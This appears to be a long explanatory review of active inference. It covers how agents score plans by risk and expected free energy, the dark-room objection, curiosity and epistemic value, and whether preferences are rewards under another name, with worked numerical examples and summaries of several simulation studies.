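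They also discuss the hunger striker, a difficult case for the enactive account. They say her ideological expectations have temporarily become more precise than her bodily ones. If precision is inferred only from what people do, this could explain both every hunger striker and every person who gives up and eats. But precision can also be studied in other ways. Van de Cruys and colleagues cite placebo experiments in which researchers changed how confident people were that a treatment would relieve their pain, and the relief changed too.

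The shivering animal has to overestimate its own warmth to warm up, which is strange because it depends on knowing its own condition. An agent that plans can instead believe correctly that it is cold, predict what would happen if it moved into the sun, and compare that prediction with a separate distribution in which it is warm. Kiefer reserves the name "active inference" for this second mechanism, which most simulated agents in the recent literature use.

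### The body's own preferences

People sense the world outside the body and also the state of the body itself, which psychologists call interoception. Anil Seth, Lisa Feldman Barrett, Giovanni Pezzulo and others have argued that the brain handles signals from inside the body by prediction too. According to *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, some areas of the cortex send predictions about the body down to the brainstem, where they serve as set points for reflexes. If the brain predicts a higher blood pressure than sensors in the vessels detect, the reflexes raise the pressure until it matches the prediction.

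The most basic wants come from needs involving internal quantities, such as blood acidity. Cyberneticists in the mid-twentieth century called these quantities "essential variables". *Consciousness in active inference* treats each one as a prior preference with high precision. The preference is a spread of values rather than a single target, and both its centre and its precision can change with circumstances. The preference for heart rate is loose, so heart rate can double when an animal runs from a predator. Blood acidity and core temperature vary much less because the preferences for them are tight.

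An organism that corrected only the errors it already had would often act too late. Physiologists call regulation that acts in advance allostasis. *Allostatic Self-efficacy* gives the example of strong sunlight, which heats the body at once but dehydrates it only after some hours. A brain that can predict the dehydration can look for shade or water before the body runs short of water. It may even move the body away from its usual set points on purpose, as when the heart speeds up before a fight. Di Paolo added adaptivity to the enactive account for a similar reason, but his adaptive cell only has to respond to a change already under way, not predict one.

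It is less certain how much the mathematics adds to the physiology. *Arts engagement, active inference, and allostatic regulation* finds a deep correspondence between the two, but warns that nobody can claim they are the same computation without specifying the model, the errors and the precisions. Interoception can also turn a need into a want only where the body can sense how well the need is being met, and better mathematics would not remove that limit. The bee that needs nectar free of pesticide cannot taste the pesticide, so it has no signal that a preference could apply to.

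### How an agent scores its plans

An agent that plans needs a way to compare what it expects with what it prefers. It ranks plans by their expected free energy, and the part of this score that deals with wants is called risk. (The other part, epistemic value, rewards plans for what the agent would learn.) If Q(o | π) is the probability of outcome o under plan π, and P(o) is the preferred probability of that outcome, then

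risk = Σ Q(o | π) ln [Q(o | π) / P(o)]

Risk is another Kullback–Leibler divergence, of the predicted outcomes from the preferred ones. De Vries defines it over states instead of observations, but the calculation has the same form.

Suppose an animal can end the day fed or hungry, and its preferences are 0.9 for fed and 0.1 for hungry. Under plan A it ends the day fed with probability 0.8, and under plan B with probability 0.3.

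risk of A = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.04 nats

risk of B = 0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1) ≈ 1.03 nats

Plan A is better because its predictions are closer to the preferences. In many models the agent gives each plan a probability that shrinks exponentially as the plan's score rises, so it does not always choose the plan with the lowest score. If the score counted only risk, this animal would choose A about 73 per cent of the time.

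A third plan, C, is certain to get the animal fed. Its risk is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats, which is worse than plan A's, because the animal prefers to be fed nine days in ten and C feeds it every day. A reward maximiser that likes being fed would always choose C, but risk measures how far a plan's expected outcomes are from the preferred distribution. If the modeller raises the preference for being fed to 0.999, the risk of C drops to 0.001, the risk of A rises to 0.88, and the animal chooses C. The exact number therefore matters, and 0.9 is the wrong value if the modeller means "always fed".

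As the preferred probability of an outcome approaches zero, even a slight chance of that outcome adds a great deal to a plan's risk. A modeller can therefore give suffocation a very low preferred probability, so that food doesn't make up for a lack of air. But if that probability is exactly zero, every plan with any chance of suffocation has infinite risk, and the agent cannot tell a slightly dangerous plan from a suicidal one.

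Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) argue in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that researchers have paid little attention to how these numbers should be chosen. They compared four agents navigating a simple grid. The agents' preferences for the goal were either hard or soft, with or without intermediate goals along the route. Agents with intermediate goals performed best overall but learned less about how their moves changed the world.

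### Why not sit in a dark room?

People and other animals find long confinement in a dark, silent room unpleasant and leave when they can. Yet if organisms act to avoid surprise, they ought to like such a room, because almost nothing surprising happens there.

Friston replies in the 2012 conversation that surprise depends on the model as well as on the sensations. The free energy principle concerns surprise relative to what a particular creature expects. The sensations in a dark room hardly vary, so their entropy is low, but a creature that expects light, food and company will find them very surprising. Animals that live in caves will not. Suppose there is no food in the room, so the animal can predict with certainty that it will be hungry. Its sensations will not vary at all, but if its preferences give hunger a probability of 0.1, as in the last example, the plan of staying has a risk of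 2.30 nats, more than twice that of plan B.

Scoring plans by risk also answers one of Sun and Firestone's objections, which they take from the philosopher Colin Klein. Klein remarked that someone lying in the dark could predict perfectly well that he would get hungrier and then die. If agents minimised only their prediction errors, he would have no reason to get up. An agent that scores plans this way can make the same accurate prediction and still get up, because it compares the prediction with what it prefers.

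Sun and Firestone's main objection is harder to answer. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't stay in them, any other behaviour can be explained the same way. People dance because they predict they won't keep still, and give to charity because they predict they will do good. Sun and Firestone compare this with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that reinforcement explains all behaviour. Skinner said that people who talk to themselves, with nobody there to reward them, are reinforcing themselves. Noam Chomsky objected that this was either false or true of any behaviour, and Sun and Firestone think the same objection applies to self-prediction.

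Friston had partly conceded the point eight years earlier. He said that dark-room agents can exist only if they can exist, called the tautology deliberate, and compared it to the one in natural selection, where the fit are those that survive. Chris Thornton, the information theorist in the conversation, was not satisfied. He imagined four camera robots at a football match, all minimising surprise but each calculating probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in view, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to see the blob's edges better. Another does nothing, because it expects images to consist of blobs. A third wanders off and ends up in front of a tartan flag. The fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. The principle of minimising surprise can't predict what any of these robots will do unless we also know what that robot expects. Friston and Clark reasonably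 answered that selection would weed out most of them, but then it is selection that explains why the survivors expect what they do.

Van de Cruys and colleagues try to make the theory testable by fixing the expectations in advance. They say that once researchers have specified an organism's body, its surroundings and the conditions under which it can live, everything else must follow from reducing prediction error over the long term. Sun and Firestone offer a good test of this claim in their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*. Suppose the dark room also has a thermostat and a drip that keeps the blood in perfect balance. Every bodily preference is now satisfied, but people would still want to leave, so something besides those preferences must motivate them. It could be further preferences, for friends or hills or music, but nobody has shown that these follow from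 the conditions for staying alive. Or it could be curiosity, as Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue in *Curious Inferences*. They accept that the free energy principle is a framework and not a testable hypothesis, but hold that particular models built within it can be tested.

Sun and Firestone also ask about pessimism. A man who expects to drink too much on a night out may ask his friends to watch him. If expecting something makes a person bring it about, his prediction should make him drink more. Models with a separate preference distribution avoid this problem, since they can give drunkenness a high probability in his forecast and sobriety a high probability in his preferences. But the forecast then functions as a belief and the preference as a desire. Defenders of the theory had hoped to replace beliefs and desires with a single kind of state, but these models still have two kinds, both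 written as probabilities. Kiefer mentions versions in which the preferences come from the same model that makes the forecasts. Those are closer to the original hope, but in them the man's expectation that he will drink too much would seem to count as something he wants.

### SMiRL, a learner that only minimises surprise

Most active inference agents have preferences that somebody wrote in, so their behaviour says little about what surprise minimisation does by itself. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, tested something closer to that. SMiRL stands for surprise minimising reinforcement learning. The agent starts each episode with no idea of what is normal. As it goes along, it fits a probability distribution to the states it has met so far in that episode, and its reward at each step is the logarithm of the probability of the new state:

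r = log p(new state | states so far)

The agent therefore gets more reward in familiar states than in unfamiliar ones. It also allows for changes in what it finds familiar, so it can accept some surprise now to make its life steadier later. Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in changeable weather. Building a shelter is unfamiliar work, but once the robot has a shelter, its days inside are much the same.

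SMiRL was tested in worlds where things go wrong unless the agent acts. In the game Tetris, blocks keep falling, and the player loses if they pile up too high. SMiRL learned to clear the rows, because a nearly empty board is the easiest one to keep the same. After training it played almost perfectly and did not lose, matching an agent trained directly on a penalty for losing. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated two-legged robot that began by sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge. Agents that sought novelty did badly in the same worlds. In Tetris they kept building new patterns of blocks, and the two-legged robot jumped off the cliff because it could fall in many different ways.

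Nobody told SMiRL to survive, but it acted as if it wanted to because losing, burning and falling all lead to unusual states in these worlds. Berseth and colleagues say that in static environments, an agent with the same reward may find trivial ways to keep its states predictable, the simplest of which is to do nothing. They measured how calm various games were by comparing the variety of states reached by SMiRL, by a novelty seeker and by an agent that pressed buttons at random. In one Doom scenario, SMiRL reduced the variety far below the random level. In the Atari game Berzerk, the reduction was small because random play already led to few states. They expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games for this reason.

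So SMiRL would stay in the dark room. This shows how much Friston's reply depends on the preferences, though it doesn't refute him, since he had said that the plain variety of sensations was the wrong thing to minimise. SMiRL learns what is normal entirely from its own recent past. If its states included a hunger signal, it would get as much reward for steady hunger as for steady fullness, so an organism whose preferences worked that way would need food but not care whether it got any.

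Even in unstable worlds, SMiRL could not always find the steady life it was rewarded for. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the agent could be safe in a far room, but the doors on the way were in different places each time. On its own, it did not explore enough to get there. When the researchers added a bonus for visiting new places, it learned to look for the doors and put up with more surprise early on in return for much less later.

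Before a game of Tetris, Berseth and colleagues also filled the agent's memory with pictures of boards they wanted to see, one with a box pattern and one with a checkerboard. With no other change to the algorithm, the agent began building those patterns. The pictures worked as prior preferences, and the agent now wanted a checkerboard, even though building one doesn't help it stay alive in Tetris.

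## How does active inference explain curiosity, and does survival make an agent curious or timid?

SMiRL learned to look for its safe room only after the researchers gave it a separate bonus for visiting new places. Advocates of active inference think an agent that plans doesn't need a separate bonus. It ranks its plans by expected free energy, which already includes a reward for learning, so the same score should make it both look after itself and explore. Critics doubt that this reward follows from the free energy principle. There is also some evidence that agents built this way stay close to their food and explore little.

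### Two ways to split the score

The full score for a plan is its risk plus a term called ambiguity, which is the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the agent knew the true state of the world.

G = risk + ambiguity

The same quantity can be split differently:

G = −(pragmatic value) − (epistemic value)

pragmatic value = Σ Q(o | π) ln P(o)

epistemic value = Σ Q(o | π) D[Q(s | o, π), Q(s | π)]

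Pragmatic value is the average log-probability, under the agent's preferences, of the outcomes it expects from plan π. In the last line, Q(s | π) is the agent's expected belief about the hidden state s before an observation, Q(s | o, π) is the belief it would hold after observing o, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. Epistemic value is how far, in nats, the agent expects its beliefs to move. A lower G is better, and increasing either value lowers G.

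Judging by risk alone, the animal preferred plan A, which fed it with probability 0.8, to plan C, which was certain to feed it. The full score, which includes ambiguity, shows when this odd preference makes sense. If the outcome of A is pure chance, ambiguity adds 0.50 nats to A and nothing to C, so the animal prefers C, which has the lower score (0.11 against 0.54). But if the outcome of A depends entirely on something the animal does not yet know, such as whether a new feeding ground is any good, ambiguity adds nothing and the animal still prefers A. It accepts a less certain meal to learn about the feeding ground.

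### A cue and two arms

Suppose a maze has two arms, one good and one bad, and an animal has no idea which is which. The good arm feeds it with probability 0.75 and otherwise gives it a shock. The bad arm feeds it with probability 0.25 and otherwise gives it a shock. A cue at the entrance shows which arm is good. The animal's log-preferences are +2 for food, −2 for a shock and 0 for neither. (Strictly, each needs a constant subtracted so that the probabilities sum to one, but the constant is the same for every plan.)

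If the animal walks into either arm, food and shock are equally likely, so the pragmatic value is 0. Reading the cue brings neither, so its pragmatic value is also 0, and the animal's wants give it no reason to choose one option over another. The animal starts with ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of uncertainty about which arm is good, and reading the cue removes all of it. Trying an arm removes much less. If the animal finds food, the probability that it is in the good arm rises only from 0.5 to 0.75, which reduces its uncertainty by 0.13 nats, to 0.56.

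| Option | Pragmatic value | Epistemic value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cue: read it | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Before the cue: try either arm | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| After the cue: read it again | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the cue: enter the good arm | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After the cue: enter the bad arm | −1 | 0 | −1 |

After the animal reads the cue, it loses interest in it and goes to eat. The cue's epistemic value disappears once there is nothing left to learn from it, so the animal switches from exploring to feeding without being programmed to switch.

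Both values are in nats, so they trade against each other at a fixed rate. If reading the cue were unpleasant, the animal would still read it at a log-preference of −0.5 but would guess at −0.6. It would also skip a painless cue if it was already about three-quarters sure which arm was good. So whoever sets the size of the preferences also sets how curious the agent is. If food and shocks mattered ten times as much, the animal would need far less certainty before it stopped looking and acted.

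An ordinary reward maximiser that plans two moves ahead would read the cue too. Reading it and then entering the good arm has an expected value of 1, while guessing twice and learning from the first guess has an expected value of 0.5. Epistemic value makes a difference when the information is useless, or when it becomes useful only after the agent's last planned move.

### What is there, and how does it work?

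The animal learns about the present state of the world from the cue. It may also be unsure how the world works, for example whether the good arm holds food three times in four. Modellers call the expected gain in this second kind of knowledge novelty. Torresan and colleagues include two novelty terms in their score, one for learning what each state looks like and one for learning what each action does.

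Novelty falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of times the agent has met a given combination of state and outcome, so an animal learns about a tenth as much from the hundredth taste of a berry as from the tenth. If the animal keeps something like these counts, this decline explains why it examines a new object and then loses interest, which was hard to explain with the enactive account.

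*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) adds curiosity about which of several possible rules governs the world. Its simulated agent plays a game with three coloured balls, which it can see only one at a time, and has to name the correct colour. If the centre ball is green, the answer is green. If it is red, the answer is the colour of the left ball, and if it is blue, the colour of the right ball. In one trial, an agent that knew the rule looked at the centre ball, saw red, looked left, saw red again and answered red. While still giving this answer, it looked at the right ball, though this could not affect its score. This is curiosity in the strict sense, since a reward maximiser would have had no reason to look.

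The researchers then had the agent work out the rule for itself from 81 candidates. It took 19.4 trials on average when it was curious about the colours, the effects and the rules, and 28.5 when it was curious only about the colours. An agent with no curiosity failed to find the rule within 64 trials in about half of the games. Even the fully curious agent settled on a wrong rule in one of the 64 games, after only six trials.

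But Friston and colleagues gave this agent no preference for correct answers until it had found the rule. Afterwards its log-preferences were +2 for a correct answer and −6 for a wrong one. If it had started with these, a blind guess among three colours would have had a pragmatic value of about −3.3. Feedback of "correct" or "incorrect" can provide at most 0.69 nats of information, which is too little to make up for that, so the agent would probably have kept quiet and learned very little. The experiment shows that curiosity speeds up learning when an agent has no preference against mistakes, but it does not test what happens when the agent has one.

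### Does curiosity follow from the free energy principle?

The usual argument for expected free energy starts from the premise that everything an agent does reduces free energy. The agent should then also expect to choose plans that reduce it in the future, and because the future is uncertain, it has to use an expected value. Curiosity then seems to follow from the same requirement as perception, whereas designers of other learning agents often add an exploration bonus because it works.

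Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, found a gap in this argument. Ordinary free energy can be written as complexity minus accuracy, where complexity measures how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs. In perception, the agent therefore changes its beliefs as little as the evidence allows. The most direct extension of this quantity into the future keeps the sign of complexity, so an agent that minimises it will pursue its goals while learning as little as possible. Expected free energy makes the agent curious because it is defined as this direct extension minus the expected information gain.

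The size of the penalty on learning depends on how the preferences enter the model. If they apply only to observations and the agent's inference is exact, the penalty cancels out and only pragmatic value is left. The animal in the maze would then be indifferent between the cue and the arms. The direct extension doesn't reward learning in either case. It can never be lower than the surprise the agent expects, so reducing it limits that surprise. Expected free energy generally lacks this property.

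Millidge and colleagues propose a different score, the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it desires. This score includes the same epistemic value. Once an observation has arrived, the score becomes ordinary free energy, so perception and planning could share one objective. But it also rewards the agent for going where observations are unpredictable, which they count as a further drive to explore. Under the simplifying assumptions just mentioned, the score equals risk without ambiguity, so an animal that used it would again turn down a guaranteed meal for a gamble that teaches it nothing.

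A more recent answer keeps expected free energy and changes the agent's model. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) add epistemic priors. These make a plan more probable from the outset if it could lead to many different states, if observations in those states will be clear, and if the agent will learn about its world from them. When the agent minimises ordinary free energy under this enlarged model, the result is expected free energy plus a complexity term. A 2026 follow-up, *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, extends the method to agents that are still learning what their actions do.

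This shows that a curious agent can plan and perceive by minimising the same kind of quantity. It is less successful as a reply to Millidge and colleagues, because the free energy principle does not require an agent to have the priors that Nuijten and colleagues use. They chose those priors so that the sum would equal expected free energy. The curiosity that was previously subtracted from the score is therefore now part of the model. The priors are also unusual because they depend on beliefs that the agent is still working out.

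Their experiments do show what the priors contribute. In a maze with two arms and a cue, an agent with the priors read the cue and found the reward in all 200 episodes. Two versions without them never read the cue and succeeded in 48 and 52 per cent of episodes, about chance. Nuijten and colleagues conclude that the priors are necessary for this behaviour. This holds for the methods they compared, but a reward maximiser that could plan to act on whatever the cue showed would also have read it. In another task, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the squares next to it. Agents with and without the priors both succeeded 89 per cent of the time, but the agent with them took slightly longer, about 31 steps against 27. The key and the door came into view as the agent moved about, so it didn't need to seek out information.

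### Do people choose this way?

Experimenters can test whether people value an option more when it offers information. *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making under an active inference framework* (*eLife*) reports an EEG study in which 25 people chose repeatedly between two options whose payoffs depended partly on the context. An active inference model explained their choices better than the reinforcement learning models the researchers tested. Electrical activity over the front and centre of the head varied with the uncertainties in the model.

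The result counts against the idea that people simply repeat whatever has brought the most reward. It is weaker evidence for active inference in particular, because a reinforcement learner with a bonus for unfamiliar options might choose similarly. The finding that brain activity varies with uncertainty is also unsurprising, since almost any theory of choice requires people to keep track of uncertainty. A sharper test would let people pay small amounts for information they could never use, and check whether the amount they paid rose with the number of nats.

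### The noisy television

A simple way to make a machine curious is to reward it for its prediction errors. It then seeks out whatever it cannot yet predict, which is a good way to learn as long as the errors shrink with practice. But if it comes across a television showing static, it may never stop watching. Suppose the screen shows one of 1,000 equally likely patterns each second. Every pattern has a surprise of 6.9 nats, and more watching will not reduce it.

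An agent that seeks information gain should get bored with the random patterns. They are surprising, but the agent learns nothing about the world from them. Each pattern has 6.9 nats of uncertainty, and all of it would remain even if the agent knew every other fact about its surroundings, so the information gain is zero. At first the agent can learn that the patterns are random, but this novelty fades like any other.

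The argument depends on what counts as noise in the agent's model. If the pattern now on the screen is a hidden state in that model, the agent gains 6.9 nats of information from every glance and gets stuck watching the screen again. Seeking information gain prevents this only in agents that already know, or can learn, which facts are not worth following.

Belikov is more pessimistic and thinks that every reward based on information has some trap of this kind, which probably can't be fixed inside the agent. His main example is empowerment. Formally, the empowerment of a state is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what it later observes:

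empowerment = max I(A; O)

Here A is the agent's next n actions, O is its observation after them, and I is their mutual information, the amount of information (in nats or bits) that one carries about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. An agent that maximises empowerment is attracted to a switch with many settings but not to static, because nothing it does affects the static. Belikov also describes a robot that could earn its reward by writing random symbols in a notebook. He hopes that the scarce energy in his proposed experiment would break such habits. A robot that loses control of some of its movements as its battery runs down also loses empowerment, so it would have to leave the switch to recharge.

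### Two food sources on a grid

Scarcity does not necessarily lead to exploration, though. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) placed simulated agents on a five-by-five grid with a food source in each of two opposite corners. At every step, each source had a 0.2 probability of switching between full and empty. An agent could tell whether a source was full only by standing on it. Each step used one unit of energy, and a full source gave 15. An agent could store up to 30 units and died if it reached zero.

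The active inference agent's only preference was to stay alive. It gave zero energy a preferred probability of one in a million and was indifferent between all other combinations of position and energy. When it always took the action with the best score, it went to one food source and stayed there, even though it preferred no location over another.

The agent stays at its food source because it gets energy there and because food sources are the only places where its observations are clear. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used the form of the score that penalises ambiguity, but rewarding information gain directly would probably not have made the agent travel either. An agent standing on a source that changes with probability 0.2 gains 0.50 nats of information per step. The other source is eight steps away, so the agent would gain about 4 nats by staying put for that long, but at most 0.69 nats on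 arrival if it made the trip.

They compared this agent with one that follows the maximum occupancy principle, on which an agent should keep its future paths through actions and states as varied as possible. In their version only the variety of actions counts:

value = H₀ + γH₁ + γ²H₂ + …

Hₜ is the expected entropy of the agent's choice of action at step t. It is highest, at 1.61 nats, when all five actions (four moves and staying put) are equally likely. The discount factor γ was 0.99. This agent has no preferences and gets no credit for learning, but it avoids death because a dead agent can do only one thing, so its entropy stays at zero. Dying could reduce the agent's total discounted future entropy by up to 161 nats.

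The maximum occupancy agent wandered widely when it had more than about 15 units of energy and headed for food when it had less. The active inference agent also varied its actions more when well fed, but how much depended mainly on a setting called the inverse temperature, which determines how strictly an agent keeps to its best-scoring action. At a setting of 0.5, it visited nearly the whole grid but lived for only 539 steps on average. At 10, it lived for 4,883 steps and spent 99.8 per cent of its time on a single food source. Between these settings, it lived longer as it explored less.

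At a setting of 0.8, the two agents lived about equally long and were about equally random in their choices. But the maximum occupancy agent made 13.3 trips between the food sources per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for the active inference agent, and spent 26 per cent of its time standing on food, compared with 41 per cent for the active inference agent. The active inference agent did not travel as much at any setting.

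An agent that maximised empowerment also stayed near one source, but the comparison is unfair because this agent looked only five steps ahead and could not foresee reaching the other source. Looking ten steps ahead would have meant checking nearly ten million action sequences instead of 3,125.

The active inference agent's timidity also depended on the penalty for dying, which Mylonas and Moreno-Bote had to set. With a penalty of zero, the agent could prefer being nearly dead to being full, because uncertainty adds to a living agent's penalties and a dead agent has no further penalties. A penalty of about 1,382 matches a preference for death of one in a million. At that setting the agent lived much longer, but its behaviour became almost fixed when its energy ran low, and it used even less of the grid. For the main comparison they chose 100, at which the agent both survived and explored.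 This corresponds to a preference for death of 0.37 relative to 1 for any other state, which is very different from the preference in the agent's risk term. Making the two agree would have made the agent more timid.

So in this world, caring about survival made an active inference agent timid. This may not hold in worlds where the interesting things to learn about are away from the food. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect the agent to explore broadly if there are many things to be uncertain about, but they did not test this. The maximum occupancy agent isn't strictly curious either, because it travels for variety and would do so even if it had nothing to learn.

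### Variety under constraint

Despite these differences in behaviour, Kiefer argues that all three objectives are versions of one idea, maximising entropy under a constraint. An agent that maximises empowerment tries to make its future observations as varied as possible, provided its actions control them. An active inference agent spreads its expected states as widely as it can, provided they fit its preferences. If it has no preferences, expected free energy reduces to information gain, which Kiefer connects closely with empowerment. He concludes that exploring is at least as basic to agents as seeking rewards, and not merely an evolved means of getting them.

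The maximum occupancy principle seems not to fit, since it supposedly has no constraint. Kiefer replies that the constraint is hidden in how the simulations treat death. They model a dead agent as stuck in one state, with no variety left. But a real corpse decays, and its matter spreads into far more arrangements than a living body allows. If an agent valued variety in the whole physical system, death ought to attract it. It avoids death only because the modeller has already separated the agent's actions from everything else, and counts variety in those actions only while the agent exists.

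This is a good objection to the claim that a will to live comes from entropy alone. It is a weaker objection to using the principle to build robots, because an engineer knows which motors belong to the robot. A biologist also couldn't use the unification alone to predict whether an animal will explore or stay near its food. Two agents can both maximise variety under a constraint, yet one can leave its food more than three times as often as the other.

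## Does active inference derive an agent's goals, or are they a reward under another name?

Whichever of these quantities an agent maximises, a designer usually has to specify what counts as success. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote chose the penalty for dying themselves, and Friston and colleagues chose the value of a correct answer. Critics say that designers of reinforcement learners have always done this, and that a preference is just a reward under another name. If they are right, active inference doesn't explain why an agent has its goals, though it may describe well how the agent pursues them.

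### Four agents on nine squares

Torresan and colleagues tested how much depends on the way a designer writes the preferences. Their agents started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and had four moves to reach the bottom right corner. They could see which square they were in but had to learn what their moves did. Only six of the 256 possible sequences of four moves (two right and two down, in any order) lead to the goal.

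A hard goal puts nearly all the preferred probability on one square. A soft goal spreads it over several squares, giving more to those nearer the goal. With intermediate goals, the designer writes a separate distribution for each time step, so that they trace a route. Without intermediate goals, the same distribution applies at every step. The researchers trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

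| Goal | Intermediate goals? | Success | Routes learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Yes | All ten agents in every episode from the eighth | One |
| Soft | Yes | High, with occasional lapses throughout | One |
| Hard | No | A drop around episode 50, then at least six agents in ten in most episodes | All six |
| Soft | No | A sharper drop, but slightly more successes overall | All six |

Torresan and colleagues suggest that the agents that had found all six routes might cope better if one were blocked, though they did not test this.

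The drop around episode 50 occurred because agents without intermediate goals sometimes scored plans they had hardly tried above plans that worked. For example, a hard goal might give the goal square a preferred probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. Each step that an agent expects to spend on a particular wrong square then adds 4.6 nats to the plan's risk (the divergence of its predicted outcomes from the preferred ones). A step adds only 1.9 nats if the agent has no idea where it will be, because a prediction spread evenly over all nine squares is closer to the preferences than a confident prediction of a wrong square. A four-step plan that the agent knows will work passes through three wrong squares before it reaches the goal, so its total risk is 13.9 nats. A four-step plan whose outcomes the agent can't predict at all has a total risk of 7.6 nats, so it scores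 better.

With intermediate goals, each square on the chosen route is the preferred one when the agent reaches it, so the total for the working plan falls to 0.3 and the problem disappears. How the designer wrote the preferences therefore affected how much the agents explored as well as where they tried to go. The agents usually succeeded even when they misjudged whole plans, because they chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that had that move next.

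Torresan and colleagues conclude that "it does not follow that goal-directedness emerges from free-energy minimisation" alone. A designer has to supply the preferences, and they regard this as effectively the same as designing a reward function. A hard goal corresponds to a reward that the agent gets only on arrival, and a soft goal to one that grows as the agent gets closer. Adding intermediate goals is like reward shaping. Their grid has only nine squares, but the conclusion doesn't depend on its size, because someone has to specify the preferences before such an agent can do anything useful.

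### When do the two kinds of agent choose alike?

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, worked out when an active inference agent chooses exactly as a reward maximiser would. To turn a reward into a preference, they give each state a preferred probability that grows exponentially with its reward:

P(s) = exp(βR(s)) / Z

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, β sets how sharply the preferences favour high rewards, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. With these preferences, expected free energy (risk plus ambiguity) becomes

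G = −β × (expected reward) − (entropy of predicted states) + ambiguity + ln Z

The last term is the same for every plan. If β is very large, the first term outweighs the others, so the lowest-scoring plan has the highest expected reward, and the other terms only break ties. If β is small, the agent will give up some reward for more varied states or clearer observations.

The animal that judged plans by risk and turned down a guaranteed meal had a low β. If being fed is worth 1 and being hungry 0, its preference of 0.9 for being fed corresponds to a β of about 2.2. The preference of 0.999, which made it choose like a reward maximiser, corresponds to about 6.9.

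The match also depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Da Costa and colleagues prove that an agent using the standard scheme can choose the reward-maximising action only when it plans one step ahead. This agent compares fixed sequences of actions. In the maze with a cue and two arms, it can consider "read the cue, then go left", which leads to the good arm only half the time, but not "read the cue, then go where it points", because the second action depends on what the cue shows. In a newer scheme, called sophisticated inference, the agent works out what it would believe and do after each possible observation. It can then choose the reward-maximising action over any finite number of steps, but this takes more computation. With five actions and ten possible observations, looking four steps ahead means considering over six million branches.

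An agent with the standard scheme reads the cue anyway, because its expected free energy includes a reward for learning. Wei's *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* compares such agents with an ideal reward maximiser that takes account of everything it might learn, and finds that the value placed on information makes them behave approximately like the ideal agent. In the maze, the 0.69 nats for reading the cue stand in for the extra reward the animal will get by using the cue. On this view, curiosity is a good rule of thumb for getting reward when information is usually useful, but it wastes effort when the agent looks at something that cannot affect its score, as Friston's agent did with the third coloured ball.

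Active inference similarly matches maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which an agent aims to keep its actions varied as well as to earn reward. *Decision, Inference, and Information* shows that the two lead to the same policy if the active inference agent starts with no inclination towards any particular action.

The conversion works in both directions, so these results don't settle the argument in favour of reward, although they are sometimes read that way. Anyone can turn a preferred probability into a reward by taking its logarithm, and might then say that reward is a preference under another name. The equivalence concerns what an agent does once it has goals, not where those goals came from.

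*What is value*, a 2012 paper, shows that free energy minimisation and standard decision theory reach the same solutions if prior beliefs about how one state follows another replace the policies of decision theory. The paper presents this as an advantage, since an agent that already believes it will reach a distant goal avoids the difficult problem of valuing each step on the way. But the agent then needs the right beliefs, and in a simulation the programmer provides them.

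### Active inference as a reinforcement learning algorithm

Engineers who build larger active inference systems often use a reward explicitly. According to Torresan and colleagues, they commonly take a task designed for reinforcement learning, treat its reward as another observation, and give the agent a preference for observing high rewards. An agent playing a video game, for example, would see both the screen and the score, and "expect" a high score.

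This closely resembles control as inference, another method that treats choosing actions as a problem of probability. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) cites earlier work by Millidge and others, who say the main difference is how reward enters the model. In active inference, it enters as a prior over outcomes. In control as inference, the engineer adds an imaginary variable that records whether the agent acted optimally, makes "yes" more probable when the reward is high, and has the agent infer its actions assuming the answer was yes. In both methods, the reward is specified before inference starts.

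In *Distributional Active Inference*, Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) say that active inference had not yet brought major practical gains to the best reinforcement learning, and that earlier attempts to apply it had mostly rediscovered familiar ways to make agents explore. Their algorithm, DAIF, extends distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole spread of total rewards that could follow an action rather than only the average. DAIF first compresses the situation and the action into a short internal summary, which situations with similar futures can share, and then predicts the spread of total rewards from that summary. This gives the agent some of the benefits of a model of the world without simulating the future step by step.

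Its preferences come from the reward. The desired probability of each possible future grows exponentially with that future's total reward, much as in Da Costa's conversion.

Akgül and colleagues tested DAIF on 19 simulated robot tasks. They compared it with DTD3, which is the same kind of learner without the active inference part, and with three established reinforcement learning algorithms. They ranked the algorithms in each run by the reward each was earning at the end of training, with 1 as the best rank.

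| Tasks | DAIF | DTD3 | DSAC | DRND | DrQ-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft robots (7) | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.7 | not tested |
| DeepMind Control Suite (7) | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 | not tested |
| Control from camera images (5) | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 3.0 |

DAIF had the best average rank in all three groups and took about 12 per cent more computing time than DTD3. Average ranks don't measure the size of the gains, but Akgül and colleagues report clear margins on some of the harder tasks, such as making a simulated dog run. Where DAIF brought no improvement, they report that it performed similarly to the best of the other methods.

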